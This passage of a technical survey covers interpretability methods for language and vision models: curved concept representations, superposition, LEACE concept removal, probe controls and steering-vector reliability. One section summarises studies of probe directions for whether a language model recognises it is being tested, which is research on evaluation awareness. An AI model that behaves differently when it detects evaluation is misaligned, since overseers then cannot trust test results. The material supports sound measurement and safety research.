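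The table shows how far the outputs deviated from the model's natural outputs along each kind of path. The last column gives the correlation between straight-line distances in the embeddings and distances along the output curve. Distances along the embedding curve had a correlation with distances along the output curve of 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other three concepts.

| Concept | Deviation along the curve | Deviation on the straight path | Correlation for straight-line distances |
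|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.36 |

The problem extends to concepts that lie on open curves, such as letters and ages. The team also found it in a video model that predicts the next frame as a car climbs out of a valley. Moving the model's representation along a straight path produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car at the halfway point, while following the curved path moved the car smoothly uphill.

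Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for embeddings that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The embedding curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the resulting path for days, compared with 42% for a straight line. The figures for ages were only 47% and 24%.

Both kinds of path start and end at the same embeddings. Adding the mean difference at full strength to the average Monday embedding still produces the average Thursday embedding, so the comparison concerns the strengths in between. Intermediate strengths matter most for a graded concept such as age, where someone might want to move a character from 36 to 60 with a vector computed from ages 36 and 91.

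### Between the weekdays

A smooth curve through the seven weekday averages does not show that the points between them represent anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved weekday embeddings around the same kind of curve in the same model, but at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. At layer 28 the change was smoother, probably because little computation remains before the output. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw at layer 28 are therefore weak evidence that the model represents a continuous week.

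Time of day filled little of the gap between neighbouring days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the Monday embedding towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of equal length along a separate early-to-late direction changed it by one to two hours.

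Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", gave embeddings on the line from the centre to one of the two days, so these embeddings did not fill the gaps either. The more evenly the prompt weighted the two days, the closer the embedding lay to the centre.

Differences between two fixed days were more stable. Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly moved all seven embeddings by the same vector. Within the plane of the circle, each day's embeddings had a spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, which fell to 0.23 once the team subtracted the shared shift. Subtracting one day's embedding from another's cancels this shift, so "Tuesday minus Monday" is fairly constant across contexts, although it points in a different direction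 from "Wednesday minus Tuesday".

Concepts that vary continuously may behave differently from weekdays, which take only seven values. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a method that breaks embeddings into small subspaces instead of single directions. One such subspace in the image classifier InceptionV1 smoothly tracked the orientation of a curve. As the curve made a full turn, some of the subspace's components went through one cycle and others through two or more. If the images contained all orientations equally, these components would cancel out when the embeddings were averaged. The difference between the average embeddings of images with and without a curve could then show that a curve was present but not which way it faced.

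Fel and colleagues also counted the dimensions used by each of 32,000 concepts in DINOv3. Their method allowed up to 16 dimensions per concept, and the typical concept used two to four. A method that looks for subspaces tends to find them, so the count partly reflects the choice of method, but the method also allowed concepts to use only one dimension.

### More features than dimensions

When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*, a feature may lack a clean readout even if it lies along a single direction. Suppose a plane holds three features along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The weights (1, 0) give a score of 1 when only the first feature is active and −0.5 when only the second is, so a cutoff of 0.5 handles both cases. But when all three are active, the vectors add up to zero, and the readout misses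 the first feature. No other weights would avoid this interference, because only the zero vector is perpendicular to both of the other features.

In high dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller. Take random vectors with d entries, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d. Every vector has length 1, and the dot product of any two is an average of d random signs, which mostly cancel. The probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most

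2 exp(−dμ²/2).

In the 4,096-dimensional space of Llama 2 7B, the chance that two random directions have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value is at most about one in 400 million. The space can therefore hold about 28,000 vectors with every pair within 6 degrees of a right angle. Allowing cosines up to 0.2 raises that number above 10¹⁷.

Small overlaps can still add up. If zⱼ is the strength of feature j and aⱼ is its encoding vector, reading feature i along its own vector gives

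zᵢ + Σⱼ zⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ),

where the sum covers the other active features. With random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, ten other features of strength 1 typically cause an error of about 0.05. If all ten had a cosine of 0.1 with feature i, the error would be 1, as large as the signal.

Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a layer needs to guarantee a small error in the worst case. If at most k of m features are active at once, linear readouts need roughly k² log m dimensions, while nonlinear decoders need about k log(m/k). A layer can therefore store very many features, but linear readouts work only if few of them are active at once. Adding a constant and a nonlinear function to each readout changes the number of dimensions needed very little.

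Features that are equally common in both classes cancel when one class mean is subtracted from the other, so superposition alone does not distort the difference vector. Those features still interfere when an analyst uses the vector to classify a single input.

Overlap can even be useful. In the word records that Prieto and colleagues compressed, "December" and "Christmas" often appeared together, and the network gave them overlapping vectors, so each helped to reconstruct the other. The amount of overlap depended on how many dimensions the network had. When twelve artificial features were correlated in a cycle, a network with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle, while one with twelve dimensions gave each feature a direction perpendicular to the others.

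### Long vectors and misleading angles

Garg and colleagues' proof that a feature's encoding and readout vectors can be nearly perpendicular rests on a simple construction. It starts with a set of nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, consisting of one vector cᵢ for each feature and two spares, p and q. The encoding vector aᵢ and the readout vector bᵢ are

aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq.

The dot product of aᵢ and bᵢ is close to 1, and the dot product of bᵢ with any other feature's encoding vector is close to 0, so every readout works. But each vector has a squared length of about 1 + λ², so the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is 1/(1 + λ²). With λ = 3, this cosine is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, while the encoding vectors of two different features have a cosine of 0.9.

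An analyst who measured only the angles between encoding vectors would conclude that all the features were nearly the same. Subtracting one encoding vector from another removes the shared part p, since aᵢ − aⱼ = cᵢ − cⱼ. If "dog" and "cat" were two of the features, p would cancel in a comparison of dog pictures with cat pictures, but would dominate a comparison of dog pictures with pictures that contain no animal.

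The construction needs long vectors. If no encoding or readout vector is longer than γ and every readout error is below ε, then the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least

(1 − ε)/γ².

When γ is 1 and the errors are close to zero, the two directions coincide and different features become perpendicular. When γ is 1.5 and ε is 0.05, the guaranteed cosine is only 0.42. This limit, like other claims about length, depends on the choice of coordinates.

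### A distribution in place of a vector

A concept's estimated direction varies with the examples used to estimate it. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues propose describing a concept by a distribution of vectors. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fitted the concept and 5,000 that did not. They drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a linear classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then fitted a bell curve to each coordinate of the classifiers' 1,000 weight vectors and sampled new vectors within one standard deviation of the mean.

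The team reports that the sampled vectors steered models towards joyful film reviews better than mean differences or single classifiers did, while the text stayed fluent. The vectors may therefore be useful, but their spread does not show that a concept has many dimensions, because sampling error alone produces a cloud of vectors even when the true direction is a single line. A flaw shared by all the descriptions, such as a phrase GPT-4o uses only for birds, would shift the whole cloud without widening it. Fitting each coordinate separately also discards the correlations needed to detect a tilted line or plane.

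### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to explain why a steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others. They assume that each concept has one fixed direction, but that the directions of unrelated concepts overlap because a model has more concepts than dimensions.

Suppose we want a more polite reply. We embed the prompt with and without an instruction to be polite and subtract one embedding from the other. Gao and colleagues call this difference the prompt's *axis*. It is a sum of many concept vectors, some of which have components perpendicular to the axis. These components must cancel because the sum lies exactly on the axis.

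A steering vector averaged over other prompts usually doesn't line up with this axis, so part of the vector points sideways and nothing cancels that part. Gao and colleagues summarise the sideways part in a plane perpendicular to the axis. In some sectors of the plane, politeness outweighs the other concepts and the sideways part helps the steering. In the other sectors, the sideways part delays or suppresses the effect. The axis, the plane and its sectors make up the cylinder.

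An analyst who knows the axis can calculate the size of the sideways part, but not which sectors help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis when concepts outnumber dimensions. For example, if three feature vectors in the plane sum to zero and the first is (1, 0), adding the first feature moves an embedding by (1, 0), and so does removing the other two.

Gao and colleagues tested three predictions with 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. First, they gradually shrank the sideways part of each steering vector. The concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the text stayed coherent for longer. But this also shortened the whole vector, which could explain some of both effects.

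The second prediction was that a concept's response to steering would follow a product of powers of sin θ and cos θ, where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the axis. As predicted, the correlation had a single clear peak as the total exponent varied. But the team chose the best-fitting split between the two powers for each total, which makes a good fit easier to get.

Finally, if the axis determined the helpful sectors, prompts with similar axes should respond at similar steering strengths. In Gemma 2B, the similarity of two prompts' axes was not significantly correlated with the gap between their steering strengths (−0.034). The hypothesis predicts no correlation, but noise in judging when a concept first appears could also hide a real one.

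### What a subspace rescues

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah replies to Engels and colleagues that a linear representation does not have to be one-dimensional. He requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature makes it stronger. A circle can have both properties if each point on it moves outwards along its own ray as the feature gets stronger. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, since each lies in a plane. Yao and colleagues note that an invertible linear map preserves planes as well as lines, so a claim about a plane, like one about a line, still holds after such a change of coordinates.

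Under this reply, probing for a fixed value still works, because "Monday" still has a ray and a linear classifier can find it. Concepts can also still add up, which fits the shared shifts that Gupta and colleagues found in web text. Concept removal can still work if it deletes the whole plane. The reply does not justify using a single vector for "the next day", or assuming that half of a mean difference produces half of the change.

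A single direction is more likely to be enough when a concept has only two classes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that a concept with K values needs a subspace of at most K − 1 dimensions, so a yes-or-no concept needs only one. It also derives from the network's architecture that this subspace is the same in every context. But some class differences measured in language models, such as true minus false statements, do change with context, so it is still useful to compare them across contexts. The K − 1 limit can also be far higher than the number of dimensions a model uses. For the days of the week the limit is six, but the circle that represents them takes up two.

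Researchers still disagree about whether a circle is one feature or several. Olah suggests that a model that placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would have a genuinely multidimensional feature. By that test, the results of Gupta and colleagues favour seven one-dimensional features that share a plane. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes a similar view of curved structures in general, and recovers geometric structure among the months from twelve one-dimensional features. The orientation of a curve is harder to treat this way because every angle would need its own one-dimensional feature.

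*How to track your tangent space* (2026) accounts for both kinds of feature by treating an embedding as a sum of nearly perpendicular straight and curved parts. A straight part has the same direction everywhere, while the direction of a curved part changes from point to point. On a circle through the weekdays, the direction turns through 360 degrees, so the mean difference between two neighbouring days describes it only between those days.

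## Measuring whether a direction holds its concept and nothing else

Some concepts take up several dimensions, so an analyst often has to check a whole subspace. A single direction is the simplest case. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) propose four scores for this in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They split each embedding into the part inside the concept's subspace and the part outside it, then train linear classifiers on each part. *Retention* is the accuracy in predicting the concept from the inside part, and *leakage* is the accuracy from the outside part. *Purity* is the error rate in predicting a second concept from the inside part, and *interference* is the error rate from the outside part.

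| Measure | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy on the whole embedding | Accuracy of always guessing the most common class |
| Leakage | Accuracy of always guessing | Accuracy on the whole embedding |
| Purity | Error rate of always guessing | Error rate on the whole embedding |
| Interference | Error rate on the whole embedding | Error rate of always guessing |

High retention and low leakage mean that the subspace contains the concept, while high purity and low interference mean that it is disentangled from the second concept. The scores have to be read together, because a subspace that holds no information has perfect scores for purity and interference. They are also hard to compare between models, since the best and worst possible scores depend on how well a classifier can do with the whole embedding.

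### Five ways to find a subspace

Naowarat and colleagues compare five estimators. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (Fisher's method for any number of classes) give readout directions. The centroid method uses the space spanned by the class means. The covariance method uses the covariance between the embedding and each class label, which gives the mean difference when there are two classes. LEACE, the concept removal method, combines encoding and readout directions.

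The earlier example of correlated noise shows why the choice matters. The mean difference was (2, 0), but the best readout weights were (1, −0.45), because the second number helps correct the noise in the first.

| Estimated subspace | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Readout direction, (1, −0.45) | 99% | 57% |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 84% | 50% |
| LEACE | 99% | 50% |

Projecting out the readout direction leaves the class means 0.82 units apart, so a new classifier still beats chance. Keeping only the mean difference throws away the second number, which costs 15 points of accuracy. LEACE avoids both problems by using the readout weights to decide how much to remove and the mean difference to decide where to remove it. For two classes, it changes an embedding x to

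x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ) / (wᵀδ),

where δ is the mean difference, w = Σ⁻¹δ is Fisher's discriminant and μ is the overall mean. In the example, if we measure embeddings from the overall mean, LEACE replaces the first number with 0.45 times the second and leaves the second alone.

### Why LEACE removes all linear information

*LEACE* proves that if all the class means coincide, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex measure of error. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class equals its prediction for the class mean, so its average prediction is the same for every class. Because the error measure is convex, the average error over a class is at least as large as the error of the average prediction. A predictor that always gives that average prediction therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

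The class means are equal exactly when every dimension of the embedding has zero covariance with the label. Multiplying all embeddings by a matrix P also multiplies this covariance by P, so the edit makes the means equal if and only if P maps the covariance to zero. With two classes, the covariance is a multiple of δ, the difference between the class means, so P must map δ to zero.

Many matrices do this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the embeddings least. It whitens them, removes the concept's directions with an orthogonal projection, and undoes the whitening. In the example, the mean squared change is 1.19, while setting the first number to a constant gives 2. This edit is the smallest under every inner product, so it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common form of steering, which deletes a concept's direction from the embeddings, is equivalent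 to LEACE if the embeddings are already centred and whitened.

The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the edit. On those data, an optimally fitted linear probe can do no better than chance by construction, so its failure is no evidence about new data. The estimated mean difference includes sampling error, and deleting it leaves part of that error behind as a real difference between the classes. He and colleagues estimate the squared length of this remainder, in whitened coordinates, as

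(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

for d dimensions and n examples, of which a fraction p have the concept. It does not depend on how strongly the network encodes the concept, provided that the signal is large compared with the error.

They convert this into a rough upper limit on the *AUROC*. If we draw one example that has the concept and one that lacks it, the AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks the first above the second. Random scoring would give 0.5. With 768 dimensions and equal classes, the limit is 0.89 for 1,000 examples and 0.65 for 10,000. A real probe would do worse, because it has to estimate the remaining direction from its own data.

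### Two subspaces for the same concept

Naowarat and colleagues therefore used separate data to fit the subspace, train the probes and test them. Their first experiment used BERT embeddings of short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. The table gives percentages. When gender is the first concept, profession is the second, and vice versa.

| Concept and estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
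|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender: logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender: LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender: random subspace | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession: best case | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| Profession: logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession: LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
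| Profession: random subspace | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

Naowarat and colleagues used logistic regression and LEACE to find subspaces of BERT's embeddings from which a classifier could read gender almost perfectly. But after they removed the logistic regression subspace, a new classifier still reached 98.7%. The embeddings contain gender information redundantly, so it makes little sense to speak of "the" gender subspace. A finding about the geometry of one such subspace may not hold for another, and the researchers recommend checking for leakage, meaning gender information that remains outside the subspace, before drawing conclusions from its geometry.

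Some retention scores are slightly above the best case because probes with fewer dimensions overfit less. The results follow the pattern of the two-number example. LEACE had the same retention as discriminant analysis for both concepts and the same leakage as the covariance method. This follows from the algebra, because LEACE uses the discriminant's weights to read the concept and deletes the same directions as the covariance method.

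On these unseen biographies, LEACE left gender leakage 5 points above chance. The problem was worse in a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, where gender leakage was 68.5% and profession leakage 38.0%.

### Why two classes look cleaner than 28

The gender subspace gets nearly perfect scores for purity and interference, but the profession subspace does not, although both pairs of scores describe the same two concepts. The difference comes largely from the number of dimensions. LEACE's gender subspace is a single line, and a position on that line is not enough to sort people into 28 professions. Removing one line from an embedding is also unlikely to damage much else. A random subspace did just as well on both scores, so the gender subspace's scores are not evidence that BERT separates gender from profession.

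A subspace for 28 professions can have 27 dimensions, enough to hold a lot of information about gender as well. A classifier predicted gender with 95.4% accuracy from a random subspace of about that size. LEACE's profession subspace held much less gender information than the random one, but removing the profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Profession and gender therefore overlap, and the overlap shows only in the scores for the larger subspace.

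Part of the overlap comes from the biographies themselves, because some professions employ mostly women.

### Phones and speakers

The second experiment used HuBERT, a speech model, to compare 39 speech sounds (phones) with speaker identity. The team fitted the subspaces on recordings of 40 speakers and ran the probes on 40 others. With LEACE, phone retention was 82.6%, close to the best case of 87.8%, the accuracy on the whole embedding. Leakage was 29.6%, well below that but almost four times the 7.8% expected from guessing. Naowarat and colleagues call this strong containment, which seems generous given the leakage.

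Speaker identity was much harder to isolate. Retention was 48.9% out of a possible 79.9%, and leakage was 54.4%, compared with 2.7% for guessing. None of the other estimators retained more. The subspace was fitted to the differences between 40 voices, so it probably misses the ways in which other voices differ. When the team fitted the subspace on the same recordings as the probes, retention came close to its maximum and leakage fell to chance.

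Fitting on 1,172 speakers helped only a little at 40 dimensions. Adding dimensions improved containment further, but brought phone information into the speaker subspace.

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| Best case | 80.0 | 2.7 | 92.1 | 12.2 |

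The disentanglement results also need to be compared with the random baseline. The phone subspace had a purity of 94.3%, but a random subspace had 92.5%. Speaker purity is more informative, because it was 88.3% with LEACE and 42.3% for a random subspace. The centroid method gave a speaker purity of only 38.7%, meaning that a classifier could identify phones from the speaker subspace 61% of the time. Earlier studies had used this method to argue that the two subspaces are nearly perpendicular, so nearly perpendicular subspaces can still share a good deal of information.

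### Concepts that go together

Leakage can be at chance level overall but still high within each context. In the earlier confounded example, 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats were outdoors, and the mean difference was (2, 1.8, 0). LEACE makes the overall means of cats and dogs equal. But among outdoor photographs, the means still differ by about (0.50, −1.35, 0), and a linear classifier can tell dogs from cats with 75% accuracy, down from 84% before the edit.

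He and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. If an edit made cats and dogs equal on average within each background, their overall averages would still differ by 0.6 times the outdoors vector, because more of the dogs are outdoors. The edit can make both the within-background and overall averages equal only if it also deletes the outdoors vector.

They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to diagnose a collapsed lung and the concept to remove was a chest tube. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. Yet among new patients with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear classifier could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, and a linear one with an AUROC of 0.606.

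LEACE also lowered the AUROC of linear diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that equalises the means only within each diagnosis lowered it to 0.865 and left about as much leakage within diagnoses as LEACE did (0.767).

Most of that leakage was nonlinear. In photographs of faces, He and colleagues found an even larger gap between linear and nonlinear probes. After LEACE, linear probes detected the removed attributes with an average AUROC of about 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

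### A working procedure

An analyst should start by varying one factor at a time where possible, and should test on whole contexts that were not used to fit the direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows what happens otherwise, for directions meant to reveal whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and put the same task text into all 36 pairings.

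Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. An analyst who held out tasks but not framings would have concluded that the direction was almost perfectly stable. The choice of framing even reversed the correlation between model size and probe score across four Qwen2.5 models, which was +0.94 with one ordinary-use framing and −0.82 with another. Using more framings would help, but collecting more tasks would not fix this.

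Fitting the direction, training the probe and testing should each use a separate set of data. All the images or recordings from one source belong in the same set. He et al., for example, kept all images of a patient on the same side of a split.

A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks*, in which the same kind of probe learns random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control task.

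Random labels can make this baseline too easy to beat. In the confounded example, a probe that detects only the background is right about 80% of the time. Shuffling all the labels lowers its accuracy to about 50%, so its selectivity for "dog" appears to be 30 points. If the analyst shuffles the labels separately within each background, most outdoor images are still labeled "dog". The control then also reaches about 80%, and the selectivity falls to zero.

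*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this stricter control for probes that predict success from a language model's hidden states. Success rates differ by position in the text, so the study shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes still beat the control.

A single shuffle can also give a control accuracy that is high or low by chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten shuffles for each of three training runs, and on one of its tasks the average control accuracies were between 49.8% and 50.2%.

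When the two classes come from different sets of texts, *Excess Separability* (2026) adds a different baseline, the best classifier that uses only surface features. Noël's results support this precaution, since surface form alone largely separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones.

Comparing a fitted direction with random ones shows whether a result depends on the particular direction. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stayed near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer of six models, while the fitted directions reached at least 0.7. For other scores, such as variance explained, random directions are too weak a comparison. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), learned directions explained 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance, more than any of 500 random directions. But a mean difference computed from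 shuffled labels would probably also explain more variance than most random directions, because sampling error is largest where embeddings vary most. A direction fitted to shuffled labels, which the study also includes, is therefore a fairer control.

The control for a removal experiment is to remove a random subspace of the same size. *LEACE* reports that removing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces left it at 0.69. Removing the same information with the covariance method raised the error to 3.24, which would make parts of speech look more than twice as important.

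Testing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a score comes from the inputs and architecture alone. In the study by Uselis and colleagues, for instance, comparison with an untrained encoder indicates that much of the near-orthogonality between concepts came from training.

Every control should go through the same search as the real result. Noël points out that the usual score is the best from 24 to 36 layers, regardless of sign, which raises the value expected by chance. Choosing the best of 24 pairings had the same effect for the monkey recordings.

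Finally, the analyst should report uncertainty by resampling whole sources. He et al. resampled patients 1,000 times and got a 95% interval of 0.744 to 0.797 for their AUROC of 0.771. They compared the AUROC with a threshold of 0.578 instead of 0.5, because attacks trained on tube labels shuffled within each diagnosis sometimes scored that high by chance. Their intervals don't include the variation from retraining the probes, so the analyst should also repeat the fitting.

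### A test for preferred directions in CLIP

All of these checks need labels. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) test without labels whether a set of embeddings has any privileged directions. If it has none, rotating the embeddings should make no statistical difference.

One test compares image embeddings with rotated copies. It first rescales the main directions of variation to equal variance, because an elongated cloud of vectors would look different after the rotations even if it contained no concepts. It then rotates each image's vector independently and at random, which preserves the vector's length but destroys any direction that the images share. Repeating the rotations many times shows which values of a statistic to expect by chance.

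One statistic is the average absolute value of the *excess kurtosis*. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve, positive when a concept is strong in a few images and absent from the rest, and negative when the images form two equal clusters. The other statistic comes from *Varimax*, which looks for the rotation that gives each image a few large coordinates and many near zero. The statistic measures how close the best rotation comes to this pattern.

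For CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs, both statistics were far outside the range found in the rotated data. For images of pure noise, they were well within it, with p-values of 0.62 and 0.81. The p-values for noise rose as the team kept more directions of variation, so that result depends somewhat on the settings.

The test shows that the photographs have preferred directions but not what those directions mean. Zhao and colleagues interpret them afterwards by finding the images and text descriptions that score highest on each. They also acknowledge that structured noise could produce a positive result. For example, a camera artefact shared by some of the photographs would count as structure.

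### What each measure can test

The table covers these measures and the ones from earlier sections. None of them shows whether the network uses the direction.

| Measure | Claim it tests | Claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelism score | The class difference points the same way in every context | One cutoff works in every context |
| Cross-condition generalization | A linear classifier works in contexts it has not seen | The class difference is identical in every context |
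| Factorization score | Variation from one source stays out of the dimensions that other sources use | The class difference is constant |
| DCI | Each unit holds one concept, and each concept has one unit | The class difference is constant, whatever the axes |
| Retention | A linear classifier can read the concept inside the subspace | No other subspace holds the concept |
| Leakage | A linear classifier cannot read the concept outside the subspace | Nonlinear classifiers, or classifiers within one context, would also fail |
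| Purity | A linear classifier cannot read a chosen second concept inside the subspace | The subspace is free of concepts that nobody labelled |
| Interference | Removing the subspace leaves a chosen second concept readable | Removing it leaves everything else intact |
| Selectivity | The probe does better on real labels than on random ones | The probe detects the concept and not something correlated with it |
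| Rotation test | The embeddings have preferred directions | Those directions correspond to a particular concept |

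## Whether geometry predicts the effect of moving along a direction

A probe can read a concept from a direction that the model's later layers ignore, so only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. Steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to change the output, and removal tests whether the model needs it. These tests can give different results. Suppose two numbers in an embedding are both 2 for dogs and 0 for cats, and later layers answer "dog" whenever either number is high. Adding 2 to a cat's first number would change the answer, but setting a dog's first number to zero would not. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a language direction reliably switched the language of a model's output, but removing it did not completely erase the language's identity.

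### Directions that a probe reads and the model ignores

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that a linear probe on Gemma 2 2B was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering with mean differences at early layers did not change the probability of the target word.

Billa predicted which layers steering would work at by using the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final unembedding step to an earlier embedding, skipping the layers in between. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which this gives the right next word. In Gemma, this score was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of task, such as arithmetic and capital cities, and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same intervention at layer 13 had no effect.

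In five models, the best logit-lens score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 concepts with two possible answers each. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with scores near zero, on which steering has little effect. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three. An earlier comparison of tasks with different formats and numbers of answers found a correlation of only 0.18.

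The logit lens predicts the effect of steering when later layers leave the added vector mostly unchanged, because the output then gains roughly the scores that the unembedding gives to that vector. But later layers can also convert a direction into something that affects the output. Billa steered refusal successfully at the middle layer of a small Llama model. A low logit-lens score is therefore a warning for single-word answers, but it doesn't prove in general that steering will fail.

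Moving along directions that track whether an answer is correct has given mixed results. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), none of seven ways of choosing such a direction, including probe weights and the mean difference, consistently changed success on new questions, although the evaluations were small. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe could detect a type of failure in medical question answering, but one steering setup based on the probe lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

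### Steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, proposed *steerability*, the measure that most later work uses. Each prompt offers two answers, one of which matches the target behaviour. The model's *propensity* is the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other. The team scaled the mean difference by seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, added each result to the embedding, and averaged the propensity over the test prompts for each multiplier. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to these averages.

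If the average propensity is −3 at a multiplier of −1, −2 without steering and −1 at a multiplier of 1, steerability is 1. The non-matching answer is still favoured on average at all three settings, so a positive slope does not mean that the model's behaviour has changed. Steering can also have opposite effects on different prompts. Steerability is 1 if every prompt has a slope of 1, but also if half the prompts have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1.

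Tan and colleagues found many such reversals across 40 datasets, most of which covered personality traits and attitudes of language models. They called an input *anti-steerable* if steering moved its propensity the wrong way. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable.

The answer format explained part of the variation. In some datasets the vector worked better when the matching answer was "A", and in others when it was "B", even though the team had balanced the letters in the training data. "Yes" and "No" showed similar differences. A leftover preference for one answer could cause reversals. For example, a vector that only made "B" more likely would help on every prompt where "B" matches the behaviour and do harm on all the others, so half of a balanced test set would be anti-steerable.

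Largely the same datasets were easy or hard to steer in both models studied, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Steering vectors also tended to keep working when instructions were added to the prompt, but they transferred better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This limits the vectors' usefulness for producing behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

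### Agreement among individual differences

Braun looked for the cause of this unreliability in the embeddings of Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun took 36 of these datasets, computed a mean difference from 250 contrastive pairs in each, and tested it on 500 other prompts. Depending on the dataset, between 3% and 50% of the test prompts were anti-steerable.

Datasets that scored higher on either of two geometric measures had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. The first measure, *directional agreement*, is the average cosine between each pair's difference vector and the mean difference. The second, the *discriminability index* d′, is the gap between the two classes along the mean difference divided by their typical standard deviation. d′ was 2 in the earlier example of correlated noise, where a classifier based on the mean difference was right 84% of the time.

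The individual differences agreed only modestly in direction, even in the most steerable datasets. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the mean difference in those datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If vectors have equal length, their average cosine with their mean is the mean's length divided by theirs. The individual differences were therefore roughly 60 degrees from the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than 75 degrees in the least steerable.

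This cancellation also explains part of the link between agreement and effect size. A multiplier of 1 adds the mean difference vector without rescaling it, and that vector is shorter when the individual differences disagree. A shorter vector in the right direction would weaken the effect but not reverse it, so the link between disagreement and anti-steerable prompts, where steering has the opposite effect, needs another explanation. Braun suggests that some behaviours don't have a single direction that one fixed vector could approximate.

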